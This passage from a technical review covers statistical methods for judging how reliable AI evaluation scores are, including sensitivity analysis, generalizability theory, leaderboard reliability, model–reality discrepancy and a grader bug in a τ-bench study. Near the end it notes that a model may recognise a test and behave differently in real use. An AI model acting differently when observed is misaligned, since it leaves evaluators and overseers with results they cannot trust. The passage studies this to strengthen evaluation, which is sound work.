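One response is to compare models only at settings they share, but this can change the ranking of factors. Step-3.7-Flash cannot run without written reasoning, so Wiedmann and colleagues dropped the no-reasoning setting when they compared it with the medium Qwen model. Reasoning was the second most important of four factors for that Qwen model in the full grid, but the least important after that setting was dropped. The alternative is to treat a setting's unavailability as part of the model, as a buyer comparing complete products would.

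Providers can also retire closed models. Fish and colleagues could not run one of their tests on Gemini 1.5 Pro because Google had retired the model before they collected the data. Evaluators cannot collect such data later, so those who want to know how noisy a closed model's scores are should rerun it while it is still available.

### How close these experiments come to Sobol' and Morris

These studies report ranges, slopes, standard deviations and ANOVA shares (the share of variance from each source) instead of Sobol' indices or elementary effects. Wong and colleagues estimated Sobol' indices, but not for a test of a model.

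Some of the reported numbers are nevertheless variance-based indices under other names. With item and prompt as the only factors, Romanou and colleagues' prompt share is the prompt's total-order index, without a correction for noise. The 97.9% that Fish and colleagues attribute to the choice of model is an estimate of its first-order index. The 46% of variance that Wiedmann and colleagues attribute to differences between configurations is the joint index of all five factors, including their interactions.

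Liu, Liu and Shen (2026) come closer to the one-factor-at-a-time approach that Morris improved on. In *ValueFlow*, they measured how far an agent's stated values shift towards those in other agents' answers. They varied the model, the agent's instructions about openness and the diversity of the other answers, one at a time from a default configuration. The average shift per unit of influence ranged from 0.32 to 0.61 across five models. More diverse answers increased the shift, but they tested this only with their default model, so the result may not apply to the other four.

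An analyst could compute first-order and total-order Sobol' indices from the public data of Wiedmann and colleagues without new agent runs. The calculation would use each configuration's average score, after subtracting the noise that remains in the average. Every configuration has at least one completed run on the astronomy task, and all but one do on the promoter task. On the redshift and RNA tasks, 5% and 7% of the configurations never produced an answer, so the analyst would first have to decide how to score those failures.

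## Statistical analyses of existing evaluation records

An analyst can fit a statistical model to existing results, such as the records behind a public leaderboard, instead of running new experiments. This is the main alternative to simulator methods. It can handle incomplete grids, but it can only estimate the effects of factors that differed between the recorded runs.

### Generalizability theory

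Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out generalizability theory in 1972 for educational and psychological tests, where a student's score depends on the questions and the grader as well as on ability. The analyst first chooses an object of measurement, which is whatever the test should tell apart. In education this is usually the student, and in an AI evaluation it could be the AI model. Differences between models that persist across items, scaffolds and graders count as signal. Interactions count as error if they can change the models' order, as when one model gains more than another from a certain scaffold. Reliability is the signal's share:

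reliability = signal variance / (signal variance + error variance)

The analyst uses existing data to estimate the variance of each term, called its variance component. In a decision study, the analyst then projects how reliable other test designs would be by dividing each error component by the number of items, scaffolds or graders that the design averages over.

On a hypothetical leaderboard, the models' long-run average scores have a variance of 60 points squared. The interaction between model and scaffold has a variance of 40, the interaction between model and item has a variance of 200, and everything else that affects a single answer has a combined variance of 1,800.

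| Items | Scaffolds | Answers per model | Error variance | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 200 | 31 | 0.66 |
| 400 | 2 | 800 | 23 | 0.73 |
| Unlimited | 2 | Unlimited | 20 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 8 | 800 | 9 | 0.87 |

Quadrupling the number of scaffolds helps far more than quadrupling the number of items, for the same number of answers.

### The link to Sobol' indices

Generalizability theory and variance-based sensitivity analysis decompose variance in the same way. *Variance components and generalized Sobol' indices* (Owen, 2012) describes Sobol' indices as sums of the variance components in an analysis of variance (ANOVA) and relates them to experiments with crossed random effects. A factor's first-order index is its own component divided by the total variance, and its total-order index also includes every interaction that involves the factor. For a test with one item and one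 scaffold, reliability therefore equals the AI model's first-order index divided by its total-order index, if the total-order index includes run-to-run noise.

In a Sobol' analysis, the distribution that the analyst chose for a factor is the whole population, whereas generalizability theory usually treats the factor's observed levels as a random sample from a larger population. For example, *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) treats three families of prompts as a sample of the prompting strategies in common use.

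This changes the estimates considerably. In the worked example with two prompts, two scaffolds and two budgets, the eight noise-free scores give the following variances.

| Term | Variance over the chosen levels | Estimated variance in a larger population |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 4 | 8 |
| Scaffold | 36 | 40 |
| Budget | 9 | −14 |
| Interaction of scaffold and budget | 16 | 64 |

The first column of variances is exact. The second is extrapolated from two levels of each factor. One of its estimates is negative because the average gap between the two budgets is smaller than the estimated interaction alone would typically produce. Analysts often replace such estimates with zero. Even if the effects were normally distributed and there were no interactions or noise, the 95% interval for a variance estimated from two levels would run from a fifth of the estimate to about 1,000 times it.

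The larger population of scaffolds, beyond those tested, is often what matters, since next year's users will have scaffolds that nobody has tested yet. But learning about that population requires testing many scaffolds, and few evaluations include more than a handful.

### Accuracy on a benchmark and on similar items

Analysts usually estimate variance components with a mixed model, a regression that estimates each fixed effect separately and treats random effects as draws from a shared distribution. For pass-or-fail results, a generalized linear mixed model predicts the log-odds of success, ln(p/(1 − p)), which keeps predicted probabilities between 0 and 1.

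*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) applies statistical models to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks. It formalises the distinction between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy, which is accuracy on all similar items.

Suppose model A always solves the same 60 of 100 benchmark items, while model B has a 60% chance of solving every item. Model A's accuracy on the benchmark has no uncertainty, but the estimate of its accuracy on similar items has a standard error of 4.9 points, and rerunning the benchmark will not reduce it. For model B, the standard error on both the benchmark and similar items is 4.9 points after one run and 1.5 after ten. One run of each model could produce identical records, so an analyst needs repeated runs to tell the two cases apart.

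The usual formula for the standard error divides the standard deviation of the item results by the square root of the number of items. NIST found that this makes the margin of error too wide for accuracy on the benchmark's own items. The formula is valid for accuracy on similar items in general, but repeated runs can narrow the margin, and a mixed model can narrow it further. The extra precision comes from extra assumptions about the data, some of which the analyst can check. Neither method can correct for unusual items in a benchmark, because both treat the items as a random sample.

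The fitted statistical models also show patterns that an average does not. A group of language models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning problems, one about small tables and one about whether arguments are logically valid. Compared with the logic problems, the models' results on any single table problem were more consistent, but the table problems differed more from one another. In GPQA-Diamond, a science benchmark, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models.

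### Small samples

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework and software from the UK AI Security Institute for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points each. It uses partial pooling, in which each estimate also draws on data from related ones. Suppose a model solves 8 of 10 items on a new benchmark, and its scores on related benchmarks average 60% with a standard deviation of 10 points. A simple version of partial pooling would estimate about 66% for the new benchmark. If the model had solved 80 of 100 items instead, the estimate would be about 76%.

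Partial pooling makes estimates less sensitive to lucky runs, but it also pulls real exceptions towards the average. That could be dangerous in a safety test, where the evaluator may need to notice an unusually high score on one hazardous skill.

The framework is Bayesian, so the analyst must state a prior, which is a distribution of plausible values chosen before seeing the data. Luettgau and colleagues argue that stating priors makes assumptions easier to criticise, and they recommend checking what results the priors imply. With very few data points, the prior can still determine much of the answer.

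In one example with agents, four language models made 11,650 attempts at the 165 items of GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. Most items had success rates of 0 or 1, a pattern that a standard binomial model fits poorly. A beta-binomial model, which gives each item its own success rate drawn from a shared distribution, fitted better. More reasoning effort helped o3-mini at every level of difficulty and o1 on all but the hardest items.

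One of their rules can mislead when samples are small. They treat two models as equivalent when the narrower 95% interval lies entirely inside the wider one. Suppose one model solves 600 of 1,000 items and another solves 6 of 10. The second model's interval runs from about 30% to 85% and contains the first model's interval, so the two would count as equivalent, although the second could be far better or far worse.

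### Ranking models and ranking systems

In October 2026, Hardy and colleagues applied generalizability theory to the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a Princeton University project that tests agents on existing benchmarks. Their data contain 29,923 attempts at single items, covering nine benchmarks, 13 scaffolds and 54 AI models. They count the same model at two levels of reasoning effort as two models. For each benchmark they fitted

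log-odds of success = average + item + model + scaffold + item×model + item×scaffold + model×scaffold

Every term after the average is a random effect with its own variance. The randomness of a single pass-or-fail result adds a fixed variance of π²/3, or about 3.29, on the log-odds scale. Repeated runs were rare, so this last part also has to stand for the three-way interaction. With V for variance, I for item, M for model, A for scaffold, and n for the number of items or scaffolds, the reliability of a ranking of models is

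R = V(M) / [V(M) + V(IM)/n(I) + V(MA)/n(A) + 3.29/(n(I)·n(A))]

A scaffold's average effect and an item's average difficulty do not appear in the reliability formula because they raise or lower every model's score equally. As the number of items increases, the other error terms shrink to zero but V(MA)/n(A) does not change, so reliability approaches V(M)/[V(M) + V(MA)/n(A)]. Only adding scaffolds can raise this limit.

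For a buyer choosing a complete system, V(A) and V(MA) count as signal, and the only remaining error is item-related. Hardy and colleagues estimated all three quantities for each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Ranking models | Ranking models, unlimited items | Ranking complete systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.97 |
| AssistantBench | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.94 |
| GAIA | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.99 |
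| USACO | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.99 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| τ-bench Airline | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.99 |
| SciCode | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

Adding an unlimited number of items would therefore increase it by at most about 0.10. The same leaderboard can rank systems almost perfectly but provide little evidence about which underlying model is better.

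The figures for models appear to assume a test with one scaffold, because they nearly match a separate estimate of how well two scaffolds agree in ranking the same models, which was 0.15 for Online-Mind2Web and 0.85 for CORE-Bench Hard. If the figures do assume one scaffold, the formula implies that a second would raise GAIA's reliability from 0.32 to about 0.48, while unlimited items would add less than 0.01.

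A reliable ranking also does not guarantee a reliable score. For an absolute score, such as one a developer compares with a danger threshold, the scaffold's effect and the items' difficulty count as error. Hardy and colleagues found much lower reliability for absolute scores, and for several benchmarks reliability stayed near zero even with more items.

### Pooling benchmarks

Hardy and colleagues also fitted one mixed model to all nine benchmarks, adding terms for the benchmark and its interactions. They projected that spreading the same number of items over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the reliability of a model ranking from 0.44 to 0.75. Some models do unusually well on particular benchmarks, and a broader test averages out those advantages.

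Their estimated standard deviations show where the gain comes from. In log-odds, they are 0.78 for models, 0.52 for model×benchmark, 0.36 for model×scaffold, 0.55 for the three-way interaction and 0.88 for model×item. With these values, the formula gives the following results for 108 attempts per model.

| Benchmarks | Items per benchmark | Scaffolds | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 108 | 1 | 0.45 |
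| 9 | 12 | 1 | 0.72 |
| 9 | 3 | 4 | 0.82 |

The first two rows are close to the published projections, and the third row suggests that adding scaffolds would help further. Hardy and colleagues estimate that 14 items per benchmark would give a reliability of 0.71 for about $8,100, compared with more than $47,000 for the full set.

The pooled estimates also agreed with model rankings on four other benchmarks better than simple average scores did, with a mean rank correlation of 0.79 compared with 0.46. But each comparison involved only 6 to 20 models, and none of the four differences was clearly distinguishable from chance.

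### How well the records support these numbers

The ceiling follows from the formula, so it exists whenever models differ in how well they fit particular scaffolds. Its value is much less certain. For Online-Mind2Web, the 95% interval for agreement between scaffolds runs from 0.004 to 0.577. Each benchmark has only two or three scaffolds, and 11 of the 13 scaffolds appear on only one benchmark. The scaffolds are also far from a random sample, since most benchmarks pair a general-purpose scaffold with one built for that benchmark. Two general-purpose scaffolds might agree more closely than these pairs do.

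Missing combinations of model and scaffold further weaken some estimates. On USACO, a set of programming-contest problems, the records contain 13 models but only 14 of these combinations, so only one model ran with both scaffolds. For the other 12, nobody can separate the model's ability from its fit with its scaffold. The figure of 0.38 must therefore depend heavily on the prior. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, a software-repair benchmark, only two of the 24 models ran with both scaffolds. The GAIA estimate is much better supported, because 13 of its 21 models ran with both.

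The pooled analysis has the same problem. The 95% interval for the model×scaffold standard deviation runs from 0.05 to 0.61. Over that interval, with the other components held fixed, the reliability of the nine-benchmark design with one scaffold could be from 0.85 down to 0.56.

Hardy and colleagues also assume that the random effects are independent and normally distributed. The same model at high and low reasoning effort probably benefits from similar scaffolds, and models from one developer might too. The records then contain less independent evidence than 54 unrelated models would provide, so the intervals are probably too narrow. Removing any one model barely changed the estimated variance shares, but that check leaves the model's other versions in the data.

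Different fitting methods can disagree sharply. The estimated share of GAIA's variance due to the scaffold's own effect was 3% in a standard mixed model on the log-odds scale, 19% in its Bayesian counterpart and 47% in a Bayesian model that treats passes and failures as ordinary numbers. This component affects absolute scores but not model rankings. Hardy and colleagues advise readers to treat such disagreement as a sign that the question cannot be answered from the data. The pooled results also depend on CORE-Bench Hard. Removing it lowered reliability more than removing any other benchmark did.

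A complete grid would not solve all of these problems. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) analysed five models on every combination of four scaffolds and four benchmarks, but its reliability estimate of 0.25 had a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88.

### Whether records are enough

There is a good case that evaluators need only these tools. Many evaluation factors are categorical with few levels, and a Sobol' analysis of a complete grid of such factors is an analysis of variance. Mixed models can also handle gaps in the data and unequal numbers of runs, which a two-matrix design cannot. Leaderboards already hold tens of thousands of expensive agent runs with scaffolds that developers actually built. Evaluators can then use a decision study to find which additional runs would be most useful.

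An analysis cannot estimate a factor's effect from records in which that factor never changed. In Luettgau and colleagues' GAIA data, for example, two of the four models ran only without extended reasoning, and the estimated effect of reasoning effort for those two was indistinguishable from zero. That estimate reflects the prior and the absence of data, so it is not evidence that reasoning would not help them.

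A factor that never changes can also make a ranking look more reliable than it is. If every run on the invented leaderboard had used the same scaffold, the analyst could not separate the model variance of 60 from the model×scaffold variance of 40, and would count their sum as signal. With 100 items, the estimated reliability would be 0.83, but the true reliability for ranking models across scaffolds would be 0.50. Hardy and colleagues' analysis has no terms for prompt wording, time limit or grader, so it could overstate reliability in the same way. They also say that their records do not support causal claims about replacing one scaffold with another.

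Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues for deliberately varying test conditions. It quotes the draft's warning that an analysis may not account for prompt format or the task environment. The comment draws on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models, in which researchers repeated each task five times, reworded instructions, changed data formats and introduced technical faults. Agents often coped with the faults but failed when an instruction was reworded, a contrast that ordinary leaderboard records could not have shown.

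An experiment on graders shows even more clearly what new runs can add. For *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) collected 350,000 judgments from nine language models that graded other AI systems' answers, with three repeats of each judgment. On MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks, reliability with a single judge could not exceed 0.60, however many items the test had. This ceiling was 0.80 with only the six current-generation judges, so it depends on which judges the analyst considers acceptable.

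Anand then had judges compare two answers instead of rating each one separately, and the ceiling rose to 0.99. However, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. No analysis of the original ratings could have predicted either result. The repeats also showed that the service running the judges had initially returned stored copies of earlier responses 99.8% of the time, so an analyst working only from saved scores might have concluded that there was no run-to-run noise.

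The disagreement is therefore more about data than about statistics, since mixed models can analyse a designed experiment as easily as a leaderboard. Evaluators can also use records to plan small experiments. On USACO, running the 12 missing pairs of model and scaffold on 50 items each would take 600 runs, about 2% of the number in the leaderboard data. All 13 models would then have results with both scaffolds, and an analyst could check directly whether the models rank in the same order under each.

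## Comparison with performance outside the evaluation

A score that is stable under every tested factor may still not match performance in real use, because every run behind it took place inside the test. The equivalent problem in simulators is called structural error, and statisticians have a standard model for it.

### The Kennedy–O'Hagan model

Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, added a term for structural error to the usual comparison between a simulator and reality. Collins, Huerta and colleagues (2026), in *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations*, write the model as

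z(x) = y(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε

Here z is an observation of the real system under conditions x, y is the simulator's output, θ is the best setting of the parameters the analyst tunes, δ is the discrepancy, and ε is measurement error. For a coding agent, x could be the type of software project, z the success rate users record at work, y the test score, and θ the scaffold and budget closest to what those users have, with δ as the gap that remains.

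O'Hagan (2016), in *UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models*, illustrates the problem with a machine that turns effort x into work. The simulator is y = βx, and the true efficiency β is 0.65. The real machine loses some work to friction and produces 0.65x/(1 + 0.05x). An analyst who leaves out the discrepancy term δ and fits β to noisy observations gets these estimates and standard errors.

| Observations | Effort from 0.1 to 4 | Effort from 2 to 6 |
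|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.562 ± 0.029 | 0.533 ± 0.023 |
| 91 | 0.571 ± 0.012 | 0.528 ± 0.007 |
| Unlimited | 0.565 | 0.529 |

More data make the analyst more confident in a wrong answer. Sensitivity analysis would not reveal the mistake, because friction is not an input to the simulator. At any fixed effort, β therefore accounts for all the variance in the simulator's output.

Including δ improves predictions only where there are observations to compare with the simulator. With observations for efforts up to 4, O'Hagan's predictions at 1.5 improve as data accumulate, while those at 6 do not. Far beyond the data, nothing is known about δ, so the prediction relies on the simulator alone. At an effort of 20, the real machine produces 6.5 units of work, while a simulator with β = 0.565 predicts 11.3.

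Even unlimited data would not determine β, because every value of β can be paired with a δ that fits the data perfectly. At an effort of 4, the real machine produces 2.17 units. A β of 0.65 with a δ of −0.43 gives this result, and so does a β of 0.50 with a δ of +0.17. Collins and colleagues explain that an analyst's prior assumptions about δ can therefore keep influencing the estimate of θ, however much data the analyst collects.

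Analysts need additional information to separate the two. O'Hagan suggests including engineers' knowledge that the loss from friction is zero at zero effort and grows with effort. *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation* (2025) recommends observing several outputs or operating conditions. *Discussion*, part of the documentation for the surrogate-modelling package mogp-emulator, suggests using expert judgement when there are too few observations to estimate δ.

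Sensitivity analysis can also help choose which parameters to tune, as in *Process Optimization Under Uncertainty for Improving the Bond Quality of Polymer Filaments* (2026), a study of 3D printing. The study tunes those parameters without δ, then fits a separate surrogate to the remaining gap between prediction and measurement. This makes the calculation manageable, but the tuned parameters can still absorb part of the structural error, as β does in O'Hagan's example.

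### Paired observations for an AI evaluation

Suppose a company's staff use the model from the worked example and complete 57% of their real tasks with it. They may be using the weaker prompt, the better scaffold and the small budget, which score 57 in the test, in which case δ is zero. Or they may be using the best configuration, which scores 75, in which case δ is −18. A larger budget would raise their success rate to 71% in the first case, but in the second case they already have the larger budget.

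An evaluator can resolve this ambiguity more easily than O'Hagan's analyst, because scaffolds and budgets are choices that someone can look up. If the company records them with the outcomes, the evaluator can compare each real result with the test score for the same configuration.

A few hundred observations are enough to estimate the average gap. With 400 randomly chosen real tasks, the success rate has a standard error of about 2.5 points, small enough to detect a gap of 18 points. But if the tasks are split evenly among 20 kinds, each kind has only 20 observations and a standard error of about 11 points. The estimate also applies only to similar staff and similar work. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* gives engineers a similar restriction, advising them to keep a simulator's inputs within the conditions for which they validated it. It also describes the Predictive Capability Maturity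 Model, a framework that rates validation separately from sensitivity analysis.

Climate scientists cannot yet check their projections for the end of the century against observations. They partly compensate by comparing different models and by running hindcasts, which are simulations of past decades that they check against historical records. But future conditions may differ from those in the records. AI evaluators can more easily compare their results with real outcomes, since many real tasks finish within hours or weeks.

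### Whether benchmarks measure what they claim

According to *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), benchmarks are valuable as proxies for real-world performance. Few benchmark papers directly test how well they serve this purpose. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. About 53% of the papers offered some evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure, 31% compared it with a more realistic setting, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

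Those figures describe what the papers reported, so a benchmark without such evidence could still be good. Reviewers agreed only moderately on the 46 papers that two people reviewed, with a score of 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. In one example from the review, exams that forbid calculators use numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score on them would not predict how well it handles larger numbers.

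Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is supposed to measure, such as reasoning or bias, and compared the resulting model rankings. After excluding eight benchmarks that had formatting problems or too little spread, they found that rankings from reasoning benchmarks often agreed with those from knowledge benchmarks as closely as with one another. Rankings from safety benchmarks for the same concept often agreed only weakly.

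The correlation between two benchmarks depended more on whether they shared a score format than on whether they tested the same concept. In a regression predicting that correlation, the coefficient was 0.275 for a shared format and 0.138 for a shared concept. When Desai and colleagues distinguished only between benchmarks graded by a language model and all others, the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and sharing a concept no longer raised the predicted correlation. The grader can therefore affect which models look best even when each benchmark gives stable results on its own.

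BBQ, a common test of social bias, shows how a stable score can measure something other than its intended target. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The correct answer is that the text does not give enough information. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons poorly. Model rankings by BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with rankings on other bias benchmarks, by an average of 0.15. Varying the prompt or scaffold would not reveal this problem, since a reasoning score can be as stable as a bias score.

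The method can also provide evidence that a benchmark measures the concept it is labeled with. OR-Bench, which tests whether models refuse harmless requests, agreed much better with other tests of the same concept than with any type of capability benchmark. Desai and colleagues caution that weak agreement does not prove a test is bad, because concepts such as bias may have several distinct parts. General ability could also explain much of the agreement between capability benchmarks.

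Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, asked whether commonsense benchmarks predict performance on other tasks that need common sense. They tested 23 older open models from six families on four well-known benchmarks, revised versions of them, and eight other tasks. To see whether the benchmarks improved on predictions from model size and general test scores alone, they fitted a predictor to five families and tested it on the sixth.

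The benchmarks consistently improved predictions for only a few tasks, most clearly for one about characters' false beliefs and one about physical events in stories. Revising the benchmarks to fix known flaws did not make them better predictors. Some of the eight tasks had as few as 31 items, so noise may have hidden weaker relationships. The eight tasks are also tests, so even a strong correlation would not have established how the models perform at work.

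### Evidence from real work

Direct comparisons with real work are less common. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) describes cases from several fields in which systems did well on benchmarks but failed to provide reliable benefits in practice, and notes that researchers rarely check benchmarks against outcomes in use. These cases show that a gap can occur, but not how large it usually is. The paper also warns against treating performance with AI assistance as lasting skill. For example, a student's homework could improve with an AI tutor while their unaided exam results stay the same.

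Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reality Check* that benchmarks can measure a system's immediate output but not what people do with it. They recommend field tests, which observe ordinary use, and red teaming, in which testers deliberately look for failures. In the Kennedy–O'Hagan model, field tests provide the missing observations, z. Field tests take longer than benchmarks and are harder to repeat, so a practical compromise is to run one on a small sample of tasks and use the results to estimate the discrepancy, δ, for the larger benchmark.

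### A grader that passed almost everyone

O'Hagan counts programming bugs as a source of structural error. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) reports such a bug in an October 2026 study of τ-bench's customer-service tests. The experiment covered 30 retail tasks, two customer languages, six models playing the customer, four agents and three repetitions, for 4,320 runs.

The grader checks whether the agent left the shop's database in the correct state. To determine that state, it resets the database, carries out the reference solution and leaves the result in place. Chen's software graded each run a second time after it had ended, so it compared the reference solution's result with itself. An agent that only said goodbye would therefore pass the database check. The benchmark's own software grades each run only once, so it is unaffected.

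Chen corrected the results by replaying every recorded action on a clean database. The replay reproduced all 33,402 recorded tool responses exactly, which is strong evidence that the correction is right.

| Agent | Recorded success | Corrected success |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 98.0% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 97.7% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 95.9% | 71.9% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 85.6% | 52.5% |
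| All runs | 94.3% | 65.5% |

The agent with the highest recorded score fell to third place, though its original lead of 0.3 points was too small to be meaningful. The gap between the two best corrected scores was also within the margin of error.

The faulty scores looked more stable than the correct ones because the best and worst agents were 12 points apart before the correction, compared with 21 after it. A sensitivity analysis of the recorded scores would have understated how much the choice of agent mattered, and could not have identified the grader as the cause because every run used the same grader.

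Tests with known answers can find such defects. Chen wrote eight automatic checks, which require, for example, that the reference solution passes and that an agent that does nothing fails. The checks detected 54 of 57 faults that Chen had planted, but the detection rate could be lower for faults Chen did not write. The method did not work on a second benchmark because Chen could not reconstruct the correct final states from its records.

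### What tests cannot show about behaviour elsewhere

A model may recognise a test and behave differently than it would in real use, as Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. A sensitivity analysis conducted only inside tests cannot detect this difference, because it never varies whether the model is in a test or in real use.

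Sensitivity analysis can still show that a claim is fragile without data from real use. In the worked example, it did so for the developer's claim that the model scores below 70. Barnett and Thiergart note that a test can prove that a system is able to do a task, but not that it is unable to. In their example from 2024, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of software vulnerabilities in the original test. With a new scaffold, it exploited 71% in one attempt and all of them in several attempts.

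An evaluator can also treat the grader as a factor. In Chen's data, the grader wrongly passed 29% of all runs. A person who correctly regraded ten randomly chosen runs would have had about a 97% chance of finding at least one wrong pass.

The realism of the tasks can also affect scores. An evaluator could run the same agent on invented tasks and on tasks copied from a company's records. If the score is 15 points lower on the copied tasks, the result does not hold even across tests and is unlikely to hold unchanged in real use. Equal scores would be weaker evidence that the result does carry over, because the model might recognise both versions as tests. Applying the result to real use would also be an extrapolation, like O'Hagan's prediction beyond the range of his data.

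### Stating the remaining uncertainty

Risk scientists have ways to express uncertainty that no amount of test data will remove. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random variation from lack of knowledge and suggests probability intervals for the latter. An assessor might say that the chance of a model producing inaccurate information is between 25% and 50%, instead of giving a single figure of 40%. This means the assessor considers the event at least as likely as two heads in two coin flips and at most as likely as one head in one flip. The interval expresses the assessor's belief, unlike a confidence interval calculated from repeated samples.

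The assessor should also rate the knowledge behind the interval as strong, moderate or weak, and explain why. The rating describes the evidence and assumptions rather than the assessor's competence, so a careful assessment based on very little data still gets a weak rating.

In the worked example, an evaluator who had only the eight test scores might write: "The chance that staff will complete at least half their tasks with this model is between 40% and 95%. Our knowledge is weak, because nobody has compared the test with this company's work." After the field test of 400 tasks, the evaluator could give a much narrower interval and rate the knowledge as strong for similar tasks, though still weak for a new kind of work.

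Wilson and colleagues reviewed fairness evaluations of AI hiring tools and found that only one of 21 common metrics could express uncertainty as a probability. Researchers gave no estimate of variability for 75% of the results, which can hide much of the risk. Suppose a hiring tool is unfair if it selects one group at less than 0.8 times the rate of another, and the ratio is normally distributed with a mean of 0.85. The chance of an unfair outcome is 16% if the standard deviation is 0.05 and 31% if it is 0.10.

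Probability intervals depend on judgement, and an assessor can almost always avoid being wrong by making an interval too wide to be of much use. Outcomes provide some check over time. If an assessor gives many events a 40% to 95% chance and only one in ten of them happens, users have good reason to distrust that assessor's next interval.
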